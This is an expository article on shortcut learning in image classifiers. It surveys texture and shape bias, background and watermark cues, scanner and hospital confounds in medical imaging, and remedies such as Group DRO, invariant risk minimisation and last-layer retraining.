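ImageNet has a cue like the horse tag, a watermark in Chinese characters that appears on many of its pictures of cartons. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) added a similar transparent watermark to ImageNet's test photographs. Accuracy fell, and networks more often labeled pictures without cartons as "carton". The effect appeared in nearly every modern network they tested, including large ones trained on other collections.

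People who tell the horse story are usually looking for a case like this one, in which deep networks trained by gradient descent relied on a cue that nobody had planted. The cue went unreported for more than a decade in the field's most heavily studied photograph collection, partly because using the watermark also helps networks classify the ordinary test pictures.

### Texture or shape

The longest dispute about photographs concerns two properties of the object itself, its texture and its shape. Geirhos and an earlier group of colleagues started it with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures in which texture and shape conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly called it a cat, while four standard networks tended to classify it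 as an elephant. The researchers proposed the texture hypothesis, that textures matter more than global shape when convolutional networks recognise objects.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that texture can be thought of as "shape at a fine scale" (*Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*). Far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, and the first layers of a network detect small local patterns.

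Texture is not obviously a shortcut, though, since an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. It is a shortcut only if the label was meant to cover elephants whose skin can't be seen, such as those in drawings or silhouetted against a sunset. How much the dispute matters therefore depends on where the classifier will be used.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, suggested a slightly different conclusion, that networks use local pieces of shape, such as a corner or a curve, but not the overall arrangement of those pieces. When they filled the silhouettes of objects with textures from other objects, shape had some influence on the networks' answers for man-made things and little or none for animals. The networks could not recognise glass figurines or line drawings, but they did recognise some plain black silhouettes,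 which have no surface texture.

Local shape would also explain an observation that fits badly with the texture hypothesis. In the 2016 comparison on Pascal VOC, the Fisher-vector classifier recognised sheep by their wool, while the deep network's heatmaps were brightest along the edge of the animal. Lapuschkin and colleagues took this to mean that the network had learned the sheep's exact shape, but a network that responded to many short stretches of woolly outline would produce the same bright edge.

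Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*. The test forces a network to choose between two conflicting cues in a picture, so it shows only which cue the network favours. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance considerably. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

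A single figure for texture bias can leave out many of a network's answers. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five high-performing networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. The networks' answers matched the shape in 35% of trials, the texture in 27%, and neither in the remaining 38%. Texture bias is the share of texture answers among those that matched either the shape or the texture. Here it was 44%, which means the networks chose shape more often than texture, but it doesn't count the trials in which they recognised neither.

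People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The researchers had told them which one to name, whereas the networks only gave probabilities, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the difference in instructions can't account for the whole gap, since people got the shape right more often than the networks got either property right. The networks did poorly in this test more because they recognized shapes badly than because they favored texture.

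Researchers also disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks remain texture-biased because of their architecture, and that more data or augmentation will not fix this. An earlier paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, contains evidence against the strong form of this claim. It reports that a standard ResNet-50 came to rely on shape when trained on repainted photographs, whose textures no longer predicted the label. Kayyam could reply that the network still learned local shape, which the conflict test does not distinguish from global shape. The argument from architecture is stronger on that narrower point, because small filters make it harder for a network to relate distant parts of a picture.

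### Testing global shape directly

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) separates local from global shape by using pairs of pictures made from the same patches, which show one object in one arrangement and a different object in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. As a control, the researchers tested BagNet, which processes only small regions and so cannot take in the arrangement. It scored at chance, which shows that networks could not solve the task from the seams between patches.

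The 86 networks in the study differed widely on this test. Networks with high scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape, including one that measures reliance on the foreground or the background. This last result links the disputes over shape versus texture and object versus background, which have mostly been studied separately. A network that can put an object's parts together needs the background less, although a correlation across networks doesn't establish which ability comes first. The researchers call the choice between shape and texture artificial, because a good classifier can use both. A network can also rely on shape about as much as people do in the conflict test and still be poor at recognizing how an object's parts are arranged.

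A 2026 New York University study in *iScience* compared people with more than 200 networks that varied in design and training method. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into solid black silhouettes and reduced others to a texture, such as fur, with no contour. In a third kind, they filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept the details inside each object but destroyed the overall outline.

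None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette was left. Because the study tested so many networks, it is the broadest evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one architecture. It is harder to tell how much of the gap is due to shape itself, because black silhouettes are rare in photograph collections but common in human life, on road signs and in picture books. Networks may fail on them partly because they are unfamiliar. The study is compatible with Burgert and colleagues' results, because a network can rely mostly on local shape and still miss the overall shape.

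### Image-text and multimodal models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned to choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP and similar models learn by matching pictures from the web with their captions, and then classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. Captions give more information than one-hot labels, and the collections are hundreds of times larger than ImageNet, so one might expect these models to rely less on shortcuts.

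The anagram test gives some support to the idea that training with captions helps models learn global shape. Its best performers included SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, both trained with captions. But DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, was also among the best, so a model can learn global shape without captions. All three are transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture in a single layer.

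Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that tests built from ImageNet's shortcuts can also make CLIP models look more robust than they are. They sorted photographs of animals by background. For each animal, they picked one background on which a CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly, such as snow and grass for polar bears. Other CLIP models, with different designs and training collections, showed the same weakness, but networks trained on ImageNet were much less affected. Since they chose the backgrounds by looking for CLIP's errors, the comparison favours the ImageNet networks, just as the older tests had favoured CLIP. But it does show that models learn new shortcuts from a new collection. The camera traces that Ramos and colleagues found in every caption-trained network they examined are another example.

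Larger CLIP models and models trained on more carefully filtered data did better on these photographs. This agrees with the earlier finding that more accurate ImageNet networks depend less on the background. Some dependence remained in both cases.

Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have the same kind of weakness. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with questions about real photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They kept the errors they could trace to a misleading association, 124 types in all, and generated new pictures to test each type. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. That score is a poor guide to how often such errors occur in normal use, because the benchmark contains only cases selected for being misleading. However, models from other developers also failed on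 these questions, which were chosen for GPT-4o's mistakes, and this suggests that the associations are widely shared among models.

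## Cues found in medical and scientific images

In medical images, many shortcuts come from how people made the image. Doctors order portable X-rays for patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department, so the type of machine is evidence of how ill the patient is. A cancer clinic and a general clinic may have different cameras as well as different patients. Researchers may also take healthy scans from one archive and diseased scans from another. In all these cases, a network can predict the diagnosis partly from the equipment, the patient's position or the processing of the file, a problem called acquisition confounding.

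Medical care also leaves cues in images. Dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a growth to track its size, and some images show ink on the skin, as in D'Amour and colleagues' example. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a classifier that gave 40% more false positives when the ink was visible. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that looked for the tube might do well at every hospital, but it would miss patients who had just arrived and had no tube yet.

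### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient network. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

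They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, using SGD and the cross-entropy loss. They stopped when the network no longer improved on separate images from the training hospitals, which guards against ordinary overfitting. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

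| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both together | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but on each hospital's images separately it did about as well as a network trained only there. The extra performance came from comparing images across hospitals. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one image with pneumonia and one without, in which the network ranks the image with pneumonia higher. In about 73% of these pairs, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. If the network ranked all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital, got the 2% of opposite pairs wrong, and ranked pairs from the same hospital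 as well as it did in the separate tests, its AUC would be 0.93, almost exactly the measured value. Zech and colleagues also found that sorting the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

Using the hospital as a cue also lowers the training loss. A classifier that predicted the overall pneumonia rate of 10.3% for every image would have an average loss of 0.331. One that predicted the rate at each image's hospital would have an average loss of 0.224, about a third less.

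The combined score would mislead a doctor who wanted to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. With a single threshold set to catch that share in the combined test, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia. When each hospital had its own threshold, the network wrongly flagged 55% of these images at Mount Sinai and 77% at the NIH.

At Indiana, the network trained on the combined hospitals scored 0.815, higher than either network trained at one hospital, although with only 39 pneumonia cases there, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Its score fell from 0.931 because the combined test had overstated how well it could recognise pneumonia, not because combining the hospitals had made it worse.

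### Changing only the pneumonia rate

The hospitals differed in other ways that could affect these scores. Most of the Mount Sinai images were bedside scans of inpatients, and the labelling software there counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues therefore built five datasets, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

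| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. Making the rates unequal in either direction raised its score on the combined test and lowered its score at Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the network learned to use the hospital as a cue. The decline at Indiana is less certain because there were so few cases.

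The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital each image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right was an especially strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

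Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test scans from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

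### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so an image's source always matched its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

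The first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second combined 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals in one region of Spain with 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital in the same region. DenseNet-121 networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on the second dataset. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on its test images and poorly on the first dataset, so taking both classes from one region did not solve the problem.

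DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. One was that DenseNet-121 was too complex, but a simpler convolutional network and a linear classifier had the same problem. The other was that the labels meant different things in the two sources. Papers tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The drop remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

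The researchers then edited X-rays to test particular cues. The letters and tokens that mark left and right looked different in the two sources. Swapping them between one positive and one negative image multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only about four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

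These figures come from individual images, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis. The researchers also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, along with the markers and image borders. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the redrawn images, but this doesn't show how much of the effect came from the lungs and how much from the other changes.

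DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from recognising COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and some of the rest could come from cues that the datasets share. In both datasets, for example, patient position differed between positive and negative images. The conclusion is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure how much the shared cues contributed.

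*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) used more varied collections of COVID-19 X-rays and again found high accuracy on images from sources seen in training but poor accuracy on images from new ones.

### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer, which should not be visible in a knee. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Medical Independent (2025) reports that their ResNet-18 networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. An AUC of 0.73 means that, 73% of the time, a network would rank a random person who avoids beer above a random person who drinks it. It does not mean that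 the network is right about 73% of patients.

The clinic where an X-ray was taken is one likely source of this information. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a ResNet-18 identified with more than 95% accuracy which clinic had taken an X-ray from the same collection. Patients' characteristics also differed between clinics. If people near one clinic eat fewer refried beans, a model that recognises the clinic can better predict who avoids them. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

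Some of the signal could still come from the knee itself, because bones and joints show signs of age, sex and weight, all of which may be related to diet. The study therefore shows that a network can predict an implausible label without any direct link between the label and the anatomy, but it does not show that all of the network's information came from the equipment.

The knee X-ray result also doesn't show that networks prefer shortcuts to signs of disease. Eating beans leaves no known sign in a knee X-ray, so the networks had no intended cue to ignore. The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies are better evidence on this point because their images did contain signs of disease.

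*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* discusses the bean result alongside a warning that networks can find chance associations even in random numbers. But chance patterns like the ones Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised would not help a network make predictions for new patients, and Hill and colleagues say their results were not due to chance.

### Scanners of the same model

Even scanners of the same model can leave different traces in their images. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied four photoacoustic scanners of one model. These scanners send laser pulses into the body and use the sound that the tissue gives off to map properties such as blood oxygen. The four differed in sensor noise, laser energy and the membrane that touches the skin, and some had faulty sensors.

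Two of the scanners had imaged the calves of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, which reduces blood flow to the legs. Bender and colleagues corrected the known faults as well as they could, then trained a network to identify which scanner had produced an image. The network's AUC was 1.0 on the full images. On patches of tissue 3 millimetres square, it was still 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

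They then trained networks to detect the disease, using nine sets of 96 people with different links between scanner and diagnosis. Each set had equal numbers of healthy and diseased people and equal numbers from each scanner. The researchers measured the link by a correlation φ, which in these sets corresponds to an agreement rate of

ρ = (1 + |φ|)/2

When scanner and disease status were uncorrelated (φ = 0), the networks did about equally well on both scanners. Bias was already visible when φ was 0.25 in either direction, where the more common pairing of scanner and disease status held in only 62.5% of cases. When the pairing held in every case, the networks called everyone on one scanner diseased and everyone on the other healthy.

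Such a weak cue could have this effect because the disease was much harder to recognise than the scanner, with an AUC of about 0.77. In a simple analysis of the corrected images, without a trained network, the main patterns of variation were also linked more strongly to the scanner (0.189) than to the disease (0.043), on a scale where 0 means no linear link. This fits the earlier evidence that networks quickly learn cues that account for much of the variation between images.

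The test set contained only 64 people, and the two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so scanners of the same version might differ less. However, a transformer network showed the same pattern of bias, which suggests that the bias wasn't specific to convolutional networks.

Training on images from more scanners can create a new shortcut. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in a Spanish collection of X-rays from two scanners. Networks trained on images from both scanners had a much higher AUC on the mixed test set than networks trained on images from only one. But adding the second scanner also led to shortcut learning, so the more varied dataset improved the score without ensuring that the networks relied on the lungs.

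### Noise in diffraction patterns

Acquisition cues are also a concern in other sciences. In X-ray diffraction, a material scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose positions depend on the spacing of its atoms. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* described a Case Western Reserve University comparison of two networks trained on 250 experimental patterns. Only one network relied on relevant physical signals, while the other achieved high accuracy using noise.

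Noise can help a network distinguish classes of samples if it differs between them, for instance because the measurements came from different instruments. With only 250 patterns, the noise could also differ between classes by chance. Such a difference might explain the Case Western result, but this has not been established.

In *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants* (2026), models performed best on the experimental dataset whose noise they had been trained with. Replacing the full pattern with a list of its peaks improved performance on other data, perhaps because it removed most of the background. These results show that the models were sensitive to noise, but the models may not have used noise to make their predictions, since unfamiliar noise can worsen a model's performance either way.

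### How researchers establish a shortcut

An acquisition cue can become a shortcut only if the network can detect it in the image and it helps predict the label. Bender and colleagues call these properties detectability and utility, which correspond roughly to availability and predictivity. Before training a diagnostic network, researchers can check detectability by training another network to predict the site or scanner from the image, as Zech and colleagues did, and check utility by comparing disease rates between sites.

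G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, checks a dataset for such risks before anyone trains a medical model on it. In one image dataset, the highest-risk attributes it found were the height and width of the image and the year of collection, The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026. None of these is a sign of disease, and a researcher checking only for bias by age or sex would miss them. But an audit can compare only recorded attributes, so it could miss an unrecorded difference like Mount Sinai's reversed colours.

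*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The sharpness and contrast shortcuts were both present in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those could still contain other shortcuts.

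These checks show that a shortcut is available, but they don't show whether a diagnostic network uses it. When the scanner was unrelated to the disease, Bender and colleagues' networks still encoded information about the scanner, especially in their early layers, but this information had little effect on their answers.

Testing a classifier at other hospitals measures whether its performance carries over. A drop can have causes other than shortcuts, such as milder disease or different labelling rules, so researchers have to rule these out, as DeGrave and colleagues tried to do. Good performance isn't conclusive either, because a shortcut such as patient position or chest tubes may also work at the new hospital.

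Another approach is to cover the anatomy and test whether a network can still predict the diagnosis. If it can, the rest of the image contains a shortcut. Covering everything except the anatomy is less informative, because the scanner can leave traces in the image of the tissue too, as the 3-millimetre patches showed. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying X-rays. Their heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but the researchers still found signs of bias from the source of the images.

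The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected cue while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Zech and colleagues changed the pneumonia rates, Bender and colleagues changed the link between scanner and disease, and DeGrave and colleagues changed the markers. The first two experiments test whether training makes a network depend on an image's source, even if nobody knows which pixels reveal it. The third edits images to test whether a trained network relies on a particular visible cue.

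A saliency map, or heatmap, can suggest which cue to edit. Gradient-based maps, the usual kind according to *RoentMod*, show where a network is sensitive, but not which property of that area it uses. A bright patch over the lungs could reflect pneumonia, the contrast setting or the scanner's noise. DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, although other tests showed that the networks also used markers and position.

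The map can also be wrong. *SPEAR* (2026) warns that explanations of diffraction models often point to the wrong part of the data, or follow the strength of the signal instead of the relevant peaks. A map that highlights noise therefore does not by itself show that the network used that noise. In the photoacoustic study, the maps shifted towards areas above the skin and a known arc of scanner noise as the link between scanner and disease grew stronger. This evidence is more convincing because the researchers changed the link themselves and the networks' errors changed with it.

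## What makes training favour the intended concept

Several concepts can fit the same images and labels equally well, so a remedy for shortcuts has to add something the labels lack. This can be new images that contradict the shortcut, a second label that records the shortcut, a note of where each image came from, or an assumption about how networks learn. Some of these are expensive to obtain, and some do harm when wrong.

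### More counterexamples

The simplest remedy is to collect images in which the shortcut and the label disagree. In the idealised linear model, a set of 1,000 photographs with an agreement rate of 0.99 contains ten such images, and the core feature needs about 16,000 steps to catch up with the shortcut. Adding 42 more lowers the agreement rate to 0.95 and the number of steps to about 2,400. A real network might benefit less, because it could memorise the 42 added photographs.

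Variety helps in a similar way, because no single background then goes with the label. Wan and colleagues transfer this advantage from common classes to rare ones. For each picture of a speedboat, for example, they average the heatmaps for the common classes that the network ranks highest and train the speedboat heatmap to match. The average gives more weight to smooth, compact heatmaps. This should discourage reliance on a stretch of ocean, but not on a copyright tag in a corner, which is also compact.

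When engineers can't collect more images, they can change the proportions of the ones they have. Discarding images until all four Waterbirds groups are the same size leaves only 224 of the 4,795, because the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. Sampling equally often from each group keeps every image, but a batch of 128 then contains about 32 waterbirds on land instead of one or two, so the network trains on the same 56 images repeatedly.

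Sagawa and colleagues tested equal sampling combined with early stopping. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about two points on each. On a text benchmark, where the network judged whether one sentence follows from another, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

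Balancing the groups works by removing the early gradient towards the shortcut. In the linear model, the initial gradient on the shortcut weight is proportional to 2ρ − 1, which is zero when the groups are balanced. LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the early growth of the shortcut weights in the XOR network is likewise proportional to ρ − ½. Their analysis therefore predicts that a network will learn the shortcut more slowly after balancing. But it assumes new examples in every batch, so it doesn't account for memorisation, which makes repeated images lose their effect late in training.

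Unlike balancing the groups, balancing only the classes does not require a group label for every image. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) lists class balancing among the methods that can improve worst-group accuracy, but LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found that the right way to balance classes depends on the dataset.

Augmentation alters the training images so that the cue stops predicting the label. With Truong and Truong's coloured borders, repainting the border in a random colour on 22% of the images would lower the agreement rate from 1 to 0.8. Their networks scored 74.8% on images without borders at a rate of 0.8, compared with 10.2% at a rate of 1.

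The alteration has to affect the cue that the network uses. Blanking out random squares helped much more against Wu and colleagues' single pixel than against their spread-out noise, while adversarial training helped more against the noise. Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from their set of matching cues, the networks relied on scale instead. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, who found the watermark on ImageNet's cartons, describe the same effect in a paper subtitled *Shortcuts Come in Multiples Where Mitigating One Amplifies Others*. Gradient starvation could explain this, because once the first cue no longer classifies most of the images, they produce large gradients again, and the network learns the next easiest cue first.

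### Group labels and the worst-group loss

Someone who knows the shortcut can label it in every training image and change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

L(θ) = max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ over images i in g of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of images in group g and ℓ is the cross-entropy on one image. With ρ = 0.95, a classifier that used only the ground could lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.199. It could not lower the worst-group loss, because any confidence based on the ground would raise the loss on cows on sand above 0.693. It would therefore minimise the worst-group loss by predicting a probability of 0.5 for every image.

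Sagawa and colleagues train with this loss by giving each group a weight. When they sample an image from a group, they multiply the group's weight by e raised to a small constant times the loss on that image, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1. They scale the image's gradient by its group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence during training, whereas equal sampling fixes their influence in advance. The method takes less than 5% longer than SGD.

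On its own, the new loss does little for a network that can fit every training image, because when the loss is almost zero on every image, it is also almost zero on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues had to keep their networks from fitting the training set perfectly, either by penalising large weights very strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Setting | Waterbirds, plain training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, plain training | CelebA, Group DRO |
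|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The penalty was 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It made plain training worse, because a network that cannot fit everything gets its lowest average loss by fitting the larger groups well and the smallest ones poorly. With Group DRO, fitting a group poorly raises the loss.

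The gap between training and test accuracy was still 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant that they tuned, so that training gives more weight to small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too high hurt performance on the large groups. In the final comparison, Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, three to six points higher than equal sampling.

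The main limitation is that the groups have to be defined using the shortcut, so labelling every bird's background doesn't stop a classifier from relying on a photographer's tag that nobody has noticed.

### Images from several environments

Recording where each image came from is often easier than labelling a shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the cow and camel example, uses such records. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies by country, unlike the link between cows and their shape. IRM searches for features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment, which in this example means every country.

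Finding such features exactly is too hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

Σ over environments e of [ Lₑ(f) + λ · (dLₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Lₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w multiplies all the network's outputs. The derivative is zero if making the classifier slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

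Colored-MNIST shows how the penalty works. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one part of the training data and 90% of the other, so a classifier that uses only colour does best overall by predicting with a probability of 0.85. That is too confident for the first part and not confident enough for the second. The derivatives for the two parts are +0.087 and −0.087, which cancel in the pooled data, but their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A classifier that uses only the digit predicts with a probability of 0.75, which is right in both parts, so its penalty is zero. However, its loss summed over the two parts is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour classifier. The digit classifier therefore has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty only if the weight λ is above about 19.

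Minimising the loss in the worst environment would not have the same effect, because even where colour is less reliable, it still predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, while the digit does so only 75% of the time. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, a solution to the worst-environment problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses, and such an average can still favour the shortcut.

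In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) tested IRM on their version of Colored-MNIST. On test images with the colours mostly reversed, a network with plain training scored 14.5% and one trained with IRM scored 66.4%. A network trained on the digits alone scored 72.1%, so IRM recovered most of the possible improvement.

The theoretical guarantee is much narrower than this result suggests. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the main theorem covers only linear features and linear classifiers, and only if the environments are diverse enough. Lin and colleagues restate the diversity condition, which requires more than d − r + d/r environments for d inputs and features of rank r. With 100 inputs and rank 10, that is more than 100 environments, whereas Colored-MNIST has two.

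IRM also has the same weakness as Group DRO. When a large network fits every training image with a big margin, the derivative in the penalty is close to zero in every environment, whichever cue the network uses. This agrees with earlier findings, which Lin and colleagues cite, that IRM works less well on large networks, largely because of overfitting.

The core feature must also relate to the label in the same way in every environment. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, labelling rules differed between hospitals, so the same lungs could get different labels. If the hospitals were used as environments, as seems natural, IRM would penalise a network for using the lungs.

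### Using the first model's mistakes

If networks learn the shortcut first, an early version of a classifier should fail mainly on the minority groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use these failures in place of group labels. They train a first model for a limited number of steps and collect the training images that it misclassifies, which they call the error set, E. Then they train a second model from the start to minimise

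λ · Σ over images in E of ℓ + Σ over all other images of ℓ

In practice, the method includes each image in the error set, E, several times per pass through the data. On Waterbirds, E should contain many waterbirds on land, although nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

Across two image tasks and two text tasks, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over plain training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between plain training and Group DRO. It also did much better than a method that focuses at every step on the images with the highest current losses. Keeping the error set fixed from early in training seems to matter, perhaps because the images with high losses change as the network begins to memorise.

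The XOR analysis supports the assumption about learning order. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that their network learns the shortcut first, and they note that the first model must train for at least as long as the early phases last. If it stops sooner, its mistakes may have little to do with the minority group. Their simulations with larger minorities also imply a maximum training time, because the network eventually classified both groups correctly, which would have left the error set empty. The right stopping point therefore depends on the agreement rate, which users of this method usually don't know.

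### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) base a remedy on this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze every layer except the last and refit that layer on images in which the groups are balanced.

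Suppose the layer below the last has one output for the background, +1 for water and −1 for land, and one for the bird, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. If ordinary training gives these outputs weights of 3 and 1, a waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Refitting the last layer on balanced images, where the background matches the bird only half the time, shrinks the background's weight towards zero and keeps the weight on the bird. The method needs group labels only for the images used in refitting.

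LaBonte and Muthukumar say their results justify the assumption when the agreement rate is fixed, because refitting the last layer could strengthen the units that detect the XOR and weaken those that detect the shortcut. However, this evidence comes from simulations of small two-layer networks, and the analysis implies the opposite for extreme agreement rates, where the XOR component stays close to its tiny starting size throughout the period the theorem covers. A refitted last layer would then have almost no XOR signal to use.

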